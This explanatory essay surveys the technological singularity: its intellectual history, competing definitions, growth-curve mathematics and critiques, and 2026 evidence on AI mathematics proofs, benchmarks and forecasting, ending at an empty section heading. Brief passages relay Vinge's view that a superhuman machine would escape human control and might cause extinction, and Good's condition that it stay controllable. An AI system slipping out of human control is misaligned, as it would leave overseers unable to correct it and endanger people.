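# The technological singularity as a way of describing the future: AI, robots, neuroscience and regenerative medicine

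## What "the singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Most versions of the prediction centre on artificial intelligence. Many also include robots, devices that connect brains to computers, and medicine that repairs ageing bodies, and treat them all as part of one approaching transformation of society. There is no generally accepted definition. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg (2009), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings in use, some of which describe quite different events.

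### The borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero itself. A quantity that follows 1/(T − t), where t is the present time and T is a fixed date, therefore grows without limit as that date approaches. Exponential growth is different, because something that doubles every two years gets very large but is still finite on any date.

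Physicists use "singularity" for a point in space-time, for example inside a black hole, where ordinary physics stops working, as Time magazine explained. An event horizon is the surface around a black hole that no light can escape, so nobody outside can see in. Writers about the future have borrowed both ideas. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who gave the word its present use, compared the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole" in a 1983 magazine column, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reproduces at length. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to make the idea popular, preferred the comparison to an event horizon. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, he called the singularity a future event so transformative that it is hard to see beyond.

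Hardly anyone means the infinity literally, though it is easy to describe a process that would reach it. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the computers themselves take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the whole endless series fits into four years. The philosopher David Chalmers, who discusses this "speed explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010), points out that the laws of physics would stop it somewhere, but replies that the limit could still be far above anything human. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, likewise wrote that growth rates would remain finite but become so steep that they would seem to tear human history apart. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among his nine meanings, notes that few people if any find it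 plausible, and regrets that the word has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. The critics are right about infinity, but almost none of the actual versions depend on it.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by Stanislaw Ulam (1958) of his friend and fellow mathematician. Von Neumann was one of the founders of computing and game theory. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing people's lives, as if humanity were heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

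Later writers have read a good deal into that sentence. It is Ulam's summary of a conversation, though it is often quoted as von Neumann's own words, and it contains nothing about intelligent machines. In the memoir, it directly follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science and turn to entirely different things, so the break he had in mind may have involved people's values as much as their technology.

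Both men knew the exact mathematical meaning of "essential singularity". Near such a point, a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, and it cannot be smoothly extended to the point itself. On the next page, Ulam describes how von Neumann forecast politics from his huge knowledge of history, and calls the method a sort of "analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. If von Neumann chose his words with that in mind, he meant the point where the past stops being a guide, but Ulam does not say whether he did. Ulam adds that von Neumann's forecasts for the Second World War were mostly right, but that the disaster he expected soon after it never came.

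The idea that machines could surpass human intelligence developed separately. According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and in 1959 the British statistician I. J. Good sketched how this could happen. Good set out the idea in full in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

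Good attached a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Sandberg both end their quotations just before it. Even so, Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought that nobody could design the machine without understanding human thought better, and he expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Much of the paper concerns a theory of how groups of brain cells work together.

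Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, joined the word to the mechanism. He presented the essay at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and began by announcing that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He gave four routes by which this could happen:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
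- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- connections between people and computers so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The last two routes work through the human body, which is why neuroscience and medicine are relevant. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name "intelligence amplification" and thought them probably "a much easier road" than AI alone, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He pointed to artificial limbs wired to nerves as a first commercial step towards direct links with the brain. He had also hoped that intelligence amplification would be safer, but reported that he could not show this. Amplifying a few individuals might produce a sinister elite, and humans have a long-evolved tendency towards deadly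 competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

Vinge used an analogy to explain why greater intelligence would make everything faster. Animals solve new problems at about the pace of natural selection, because solutions have to be tried out in the world. People can try them out in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this faster still would stand to us roughly as we stand to animals. But Vinge expected "strong superhumanity" to differ from us in kind, which he thought mattered more than speed. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time, he reasoned, would probably never arrive at a human insight. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, rapid progress would yield only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed, and he would not call that a singularity. He also described how the singularity might fail to happen.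 If engineers could not automate the growing complexity of design, hardware improvement would level off, leaving very powerful machines but no superhuman mind.

Kurzweil made the human body central to the idea. In his 2005 account, the singularity is the culmination of a merger between people and their technology, after which no distinction remains between human and machine. According to the question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near*, machine intelligence first matches and then far surpasses human intelligence, and then microscopic intelligent robots work inside the body and brain to lengthen life and expand thought. He added that the change would feel like a rupture to people who had stayed biological. Those who had merged with machines could presumably keep up. Brain interfaces are therefore a way to take part in the change, and longer life is a way to be alive when it comes.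 Kurzweil had earlier co-written a health book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*.

His 2024 sequel keeps the plan. In a passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects engineers, with the help of superhuman AI, to extend the outer layer of the brain with "layers of virtual neurons" held in remote computers. In the publisher's outline of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI exceeds human levels, then becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, and people can connect their brains to it by 2045. The outline uses the word "Singularity" only for that last step. Vinge's definition would put the singularity years earlier, when the superhuman mind arrives, even if brain links did not yet work.

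### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, sorted the confused uses of "the singularity" into three schools of thought in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

| Sense | Core claim | Strong claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates how much change is coming. | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when key inventions will arrive. |
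| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before. | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs quickly to superintelligence. |

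Yudkowsky put Kurzweil in the first school, Vinge in the second, and Good and himself in the third. The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends today's curve of computer power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong horizon claim by predicting what lies beyond the horizon. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, since faster minds should by then have bent the curve upwards. Kurzweil is open to the same criticism whenever he says the singularity is hard to see beyond and then describes what people will do after it. Yudkowsky's grouping is a little too neat, though. As Sandberg noticed, Vinge's essay contains all three ideas, and Vinge called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, with unpredictability as a consequence.

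Chalmers, for example, holds one of these views without the others. He takes the argument for an intelligence explosion seriously and uses the word "singularity" only for that explosion. He rejects using hardware trends to predict when AI will arrive, because he thinks the real obstacle is finding the right software. He also spends much of his paper reasoning about life after the singularity, which would be pointless if nothing about it could be predicted.

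Of the three bold claims, the strong horizon claim is the weakest. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whose moves could be predicted only by someone who played as well as it did. But a spectator who could not guess a single move could still have predicted that it would beat most people. A contributor to an early debate about Vinge's essay, preserved by George Mason University, argued similarly that ants understand almost nothing about people but can still anticipate some of what people do. These objections still allow a more limited claim, that forecasts lose detail as the minds that shape events become less like ours.

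The singularity is related to, but distinct from, superintelligence and an intelligence explosion. A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. Chalmers suggests as a yardstick a mind as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. An *intelligence explosion* is a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems. The *singularity* is the period of social change that either might bring about.

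Any one of these can happen without the others. In the simplest model that Sandberg reviews, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. The machines eventually surpass humans and keep getting more intelligent, even though their progress never accelerates and no machine improves itself. The change would still look sudden, because people barely notice differences between systems that are all well below human level. An intelligence explosion could also start and then stall before reaching superintelligence. Some researchers now use "intelligence explosion" for a large but finite change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, describes AI that can replace human researchers and so drives a century of technological progress in a decade. Businesses use "singularity" even more loosely. At Singularity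 University, founded to teach executives about fast-improving technologies, the word has meant little more than the disruption of an industry, according to Transpolitica, as when digital cameras displaced film.

### The singularity as a frame

As well as describing, a word that covers so many claims groups facts and points towards a conclusion. Communication scholars call this framing. Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting certain parts of a situation and giving them more "salience", meaning that they become easier to notice, understand and remember. A full frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a recommended remedy. In his example, American reporters during the Cold War identified certain foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged their conduct to be atheistic aggression, and commended American support for the other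 side.

Kurzweil's account of the singularity has all four parts. The problem is that human bodies, brains and institutions are too slow for the coming change. The cause is technology that improves technology, especially intelligence beyond the human level. The judgment is favourable because Kurzweil expects the change to overcome poverty and pollution and lengthen life, and because he thinks people fulfil their nature by going beyond their biology. The remedy is for people to merge with machines.

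Vinge kept the problem and the cause but changed the rest. He thought human extinction was possible, and wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits. He thought a ban would be useless because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that someone else would get there first. The remaining option was to set the starting conditions as well as possible. Two people can therefore agree on nearly every factual claim in the story and still draw opposite advice from it.

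Framing can change people's opinions even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the experimenters described the first programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it. Framing does not always have this effect, and Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it has influenced readers.

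He gives as much weight to what a frame leaves out as to what it contains. The singularity story is most likely to leave out differences in pace between fields. It attributes change in computing, robotics, neuroscience and medicine to a single cause, accelerating technology. Yet a programmer can copy software in seconds, while a doctor testing whether a treatment lengthens life has to wait for the patients to grow old.

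## The argument from accelerating growth curves

Kurzweil puts computing, neuroscience and medicine into one forecast because he thinks they all follow the same kind of curve. His "law of accelerating returns" is the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) traced the pattern from the first cells to the World Wide Web and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He based this number on his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which alone would give nearly 15,000 years of progress, and on his belief that the doubling was itself speeding up.

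### From computing per dollar to a new society

Kurzweil's best evidence concerns computers. He plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of his own day. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He drew similar charts for computer memory, communications and the number of machines on the internet.

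Kurzweil explains the accelerating growth of computing by two feedback loops. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, and as computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it, which pays for further improvement. Each approach eventually reaches its limits, and engineers then switch to another. By his count, integrated circuits were the fifth approach, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Their growth followed Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

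Kurzweil also expressed the loops as equations. He assumed that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use, which together give exponential growth. When he added spending that also grows exponentially, he got what he called a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He made an algebra error in this step. The formula he derived has time squared in the exponent, so it grows more slowly than a double exponential, though the one he fitted to the data is a true double exponential. None of these formulas reaches infinity in a finite time.

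Kurzweil's model depends heavily on the assumption that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. He called this assumption conservative because good ideas in computer design multiply one another's effects. If computing power rose even slightly faster than that, the model would reach infinity at a finite date. If it rose more slowly, the first loop would no longer produce exponential growth on its own, and only exponentially rising spending would sustain that growth.

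Kurzweil's argument goes from the chart to a transformed society in several steps, and the chart supports only the first. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which is 100 billion neurons times 1,000 connections each times 200 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023, and as much as all human brains together in about 2049. He accepted that hardware was not enough, and expected researchers to develop the software by scanning the brain in finer and finer detail and copying its methods. By about 2030, they would scan it with robots the size of blood cells. Machines can copy a skill from one another in seconds, so he thought they would pass human level as soon as they reached it. People and machines would then merge, and the economy would speed up along with the technology.

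That last step was tested early, when Kurzweil wrote in January 2001 that the growth of the 1990s economy was not a bubble and that share prices should triple once investors understood exponential growth. Share prices fell for most of the next two years. This shows that the economic forecast depends only loosely on the hardware chart, though it hardly refutes a claim about computers.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

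Growth that gets "faster and faster" can end in very different ways. In the equations below, x is the size of whatever is growing, t is time, and k sets the speed.

Exponential growth follows dx/dt = kx. The percentage growth rate never changes, every doubling takes the same time, and x never becomes infinite.

Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx^(1+e), where e is any number above zero. The percentage rate rises with x, so the doubling times shrink and add up to a finite total, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Starting from x0, the quantity becomes infinite at t* = 1/(e·k·x0^e). *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies the same condition to AI. Capability can become infinite in finite time if its growth depends on a power of capability greater than one, but cannot if the power is one or less and the multiplier stays bounded. Exponential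 growth, where the power is exactly one, is the borderline case. People often confuse it with hyperbolic growth, as a 2007 US congressional study did.

Logistic growth follows dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L), where L is a ceiling. While x is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The percentage growth rate has halved by the time x reaches half the ceiling, and it falls towards zero as x approaches L, which gives an S-shaped curve.

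Suppose that x starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so all three versions start out growing at about 10 percent a year. Let e be 0.1, so the version with e reaches infinity after 1/(0.1 × 0.1 × 1) = 100 years, and let the logistic ceiling be 1,000.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 2.71 |
| 20 | 7.39 | 9.31 | 7.34 |
| 50 | 148 | 1,024 | 129 |
| 90 | 8,103 | 10 billion | 890 |
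| 100 | 22,026 | infinite | 957 |

After ten years the highest and lowest values are about 6 percent apart, which is less than the error in a lot of historical data. A forecaster would have to estimate k, and an exponential with k set to 0.11 stays within 5 percent of the hyperbolic curve for all twenty years, so the hyperbolic curve's apparent separation from the others by year 20 would be hard to detect. The ceiling is even harder to detect. Raising it from a thousand to a million changes the logistic value at year 20 by less than 1 percent, so the early data contain almost no information about where growth will stop.

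### The population formula that ran out in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a hyperbolic formula for the number of people on Earth. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, calls it surprisingly accurate. They had fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, covering the time from the birth of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7 percent:

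N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Its reasoning resembled Kurzweil's. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as it gets larger, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may get better at supporting further growth. In the notation above, e is about 1.01, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the population becomes infinite. That happens when the denominator reaches zero, on 13 November 2026, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday.

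| Start of year | Formula | Real population (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

When the day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

For a long time the formula seemed to work. According to Willms, population was still higher than it predicted in 1994, halfway between publication and doomsday. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have used their method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the forecast appeared to improve with more data.

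The break from the hyperbolic curve was visible in the population's growth rate decades before it was obvious in the total. The rate peaked at slightly above 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then fell as people began to have fewer children. To stay on the curve, it had to keep rising, to 3.7 percent by 2000 and 14 percent by 2020. The same check works for any claim of hyperbolic growth, since growth is hyperbolic only while its percentage rate keeps rising.

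The three authors did not really expect an infinite population. They wrote the paper partly as a joke and partly to argue for birth control, which they thought would have to halve the birth rate. The trend ended because people changed their behaviour, which the equation did not allow for. When a formula gives infinity at some date, it will usually stop applying before then. *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011) looks at technology in this way, borrowing the physicists' term for a change of regime such as water turning to steam.

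### S-curves and the choice of milestones

Kurzweil's curve does not reach infinity on a particular date, so it cannot fail in quite that way, but it could still flatten. Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, has argued that it must, because growth in nature and markets follows S-curves, and apparently exponential growth is only the first part of an S-curve.

Kurzweil accepts that growth in each technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but he argues that engineers then move to another approach, so overall growth remains exponential. He counts at least four such shifts in computing. He also rejects the comparison with rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until the food runs out, because technological progress adds to the tools and ideas it depends on. He wrote that computing has physical limits, but that they would not matter for a century or more.

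Computing has moved from one kind of component to another, and critics who predicted that the trend would end when a component reached its limits were wrong several times. Still, a series of S-curves does not always add up to exponential growth. If each new S-curve goes ten times higher than the last and arrives a decade later, the total rises tenfold every decade. If each adds only the same amount as the last, the total grows in a straight line, or more slowly if the gaps between S-curves keep getting longer. Exponential growth therefore depends on the size and timing of the next S-curve, which Kurzweil can predict only from the past pattern.

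Modis's other objection concerns Kurzweil's longest charts, which plot milestones instead of machines. The first cells took billions of years to develop, major steps in the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands, and by 2001 a major shift took only a few years. Modis, whose own collection of milestones Kurzweil used in his 2005 book, argued that the choice of events largely decides the result. People know more about the recent past and so list more events from it. If a list has one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago, the gaps shrink tenfold each time. Change then seems to accelerate toward the date the list was made, whether that is 2026 or 1500. Modis also found that his milestones fitted a logistic curve, on which the rate of change was already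 near its peak.

Kurzweil replied in the book that he had compared fifteen lists, some from reference works, and found the same acceleration in all of them. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but it does not remove a bias that every compiler of such lists shares. The milestone charts are also much weaker evidence than the data on the 49 computers, whose speeds and prices are documented.

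A similar problem affects the date of the singularity. Kurzweil described the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, but an exponential has no such phase. If the graph's vertical axis covers a larger range, the curve starts to look steep in a later year. The writer Kevin Kelly made this criticism in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered with his comparison of the singularity to an event horizon. Under that comparison, the date depends on how much change people can follow, which none of his charts measure.

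### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged the inference from hardware progress to software progress in an article for MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast machines, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

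Allen and Greaves's main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find between its neurons, so that understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more". Kurzweil thinks that knowledge makes the next discovery easier, while Allen and Greaves thought that in brain research it makes the next discovery harder.

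Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. His main scientific reply, already sketched in that essay, was that the human genome is too small to specify every circuit in the brain separately. It holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, which leaves roughly 100 million bytes for the brain's initial design, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time. The brain must therefore repeat a limited number of patterns, and researchers need only understand those patterns.

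The genome argument limits how long the instructions for building a brain can be. It is less helpful for judging how hard they are to work out, because living cells can turn a short set of instructions into something very complicated. Kurzweil himself estimated that learning from the world makes the brain more than ten million times more complex than its initial design.

Events since then have gone against Allen and Greaves on AI but have not settled the argument about brains. Engineers took the third route, training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. By 2026 these systems could do much of the mental work that Allen and Greaves had thought would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. Neuroscientists still do not have that understanding. The complexity brake may therefore hold for neuroscience, but it was a poor guide to when machines would become capable.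 Kurzweil deserves some credit for suggesting that neural networks be trained to read and then given all the world's literature, although he thought copying the brain was the more compelling plan.

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet makes a broader version of the objection. He argues that science advances at a steady rate even though the number of scientists and engineers grows exponentially, because later discoveries take more work. He rejects patent counts as evidence of acceleration because they measure how many people work in a field, not how fast it advances. If he is right, accelerating returns and the complexity brake roughly cancel out. His claim assumes that the additional researchers are human rather than AI systems, and, like Kurzweil's, it is hard to test because there is no agreed unit of scientific progress.

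### Where computing stands in 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips enter the data. The percentage growth rate has fallen over these few years, so chip sales have not grown hyperbolically in that time.

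Growth has been steadier over the longer record. According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable AI models has risen about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or more than ten-billion-fold in sixteen years. Growth at a roughly constant rate for that long looks exponential, but so does the first part of a logistic curve.

Both figures measure total computing, which also grows when spending rises, whereas Kurzweil plotted computing per dollar. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and its growth at fourfold a year. At that pace, it would pass the world economy's present annual output, about $120 trillion, within six years. The growth in computing that comes from higher spending therefore has to level off, probably well before then.

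The price of computing has fallen more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one very large data centre, built by Amazon for Anthropic, at about $35 billion for the equivalent of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $50,000 a chip. An H100 performs about 10^15 basic operations per second, so $1,000 buys about 2 × 10^13 operations per second, a thousandth of what he projected for 2023. Inflation, the cost of the buildings and the use of less precise arithmetic could account for perhaps a factor of ten of this gap.

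Software and chip design have made up some of the difference. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Better algorithms and hardware both contribute, and the range is so wide that it makes little sense to speak of a single rate of progress. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A chart of instructions per second does not capture these gains, so Kurzweil's curve may understate progress in AI even though it was far too optimistic about hardware prices.

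## Machines that outperform people at mental work

Cheaper computing brings a singularity closer only if it produces more capable minds. By late 2026 AI had helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, yet the best systems still fell short of a professional on most paid freelance projects. Whether these systems are "superhuman" depends on how the word is defined.

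### What counts as superhuman

Whether a machine counts as superhuman depends on whom it is compared with. Beating the average person is easy in many subjects, because the average person knows no number theory and cannot draw up a floor plan. Beating the best living expert is much harder, and beating all the experts together is harder still, because they can divide up a problem, correct one another's mistakes and work on it for generations.

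A superintelligence must outperform people by a large margin in nearly all mental work. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess but could do nothing else. No publicly known system met this standard in 2026.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished minds that do what people do but faster, large groups of minds that together achieve more than any existing group, and minds that think better. Speed and large numbers are already common in AI. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model the company released in November 2026, describes it coordinating more than a thousand subordinate agents. Better thinking is the hardest to demonstrate, because a fast enough system, or a large enough group of systems, may reach the same answer by trying more things.

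### Proofs of famous open problems

AI has most clearly gone beyond all the experts together in mathematics, where an open problem is one that none of them has solved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026) calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. OpenAI also released ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science that year.

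In September OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" in a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The question was one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, and only the second anyone had solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

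The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in stages over about three months. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below any given size stays very close to a known estimate. In August an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). By mid-October an AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, and human experts had worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis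 that he had found with Claude.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that, given set theory, they cannot accept a false proof.

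Claude and a mathematician together proved the Riemann hypothesis, which all mathematicians had failed to do in 167 years. How much of this was Claude's doing is less clear. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he directed the work, beginning in an easier area of mathematics and then moving to one that seemed to let him combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. OpenAI's mass release of results in October is better evidence of what AI can do alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Williams puts the number at 706.

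Mathematicians also do not yet know how good the thinking in the Riemann proof is. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the code. The checks show that the hypothesis is true but not why. Williams notes that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

Experts did not expect this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

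Famous AI proofs don't show how often AI succeeds, because nobody publishes a full list of the problems on which it made no progress. To measure that, researchers have to choose the questions in advance.

### Research calculations and exam questions

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this for theoretical physics, using 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A world expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI. One problem requires finding a paper about black holes in five-dimensional space-time, reworking its equations for four dimensions and solving them numerically. A researcher who had co-written the paper took about a day to do this.

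Five AI systems attempted every problem twice, once with web access and once without, and got no hints from people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web access and 46 without, and its average cost with web access was $2.33 a problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 both times. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 had the lowest score with web access, at 21. Some of the weaker models made mistakes that an expert would have spotted, such as using the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

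The researchers first thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found the errors in the specialists' own solutions. A test that takes its answers from experts can usually show only that a machine equals them, so these disagreements are the most direct evidence that Astra was sometimes better. Astra also covered eleven areas of physics, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

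These were still what the researchers call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. Someone else had already chosen the theory and found a question worth asking. In the researchers' experience, which they say they cannot quantify, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and they tend to propose new problems that people find dull. Marking by final answer is also limited, because a matching number does not show that the argument behind it is valid, as *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out.

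Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects, with difficult questions written by specialists in fields from mathematics to the humanities. The best model scored 8 percent when Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools such as web search. The gain is very large, but it only shows improvement over earlier models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that this is a problem with benchmarks in general, because their designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than by what people can do.

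### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting contests make the human comparison directly, and nobody can look up the answers because the events have not happened yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' average lead per question:

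| Period | Professionals' lead (points) |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer result was a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93 percent of the time. Individually, however, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. Adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points a question below the professionals.

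The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place and AI held five of the top ten positions. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Some of their advantage may come from being able to keep updating hundreds of forecasts, a task that bores people. This evidence suggests that AI forecasts about as well as skilled professionals, which is far short of forecasting better than all of them together.

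### Paid work from start to finish

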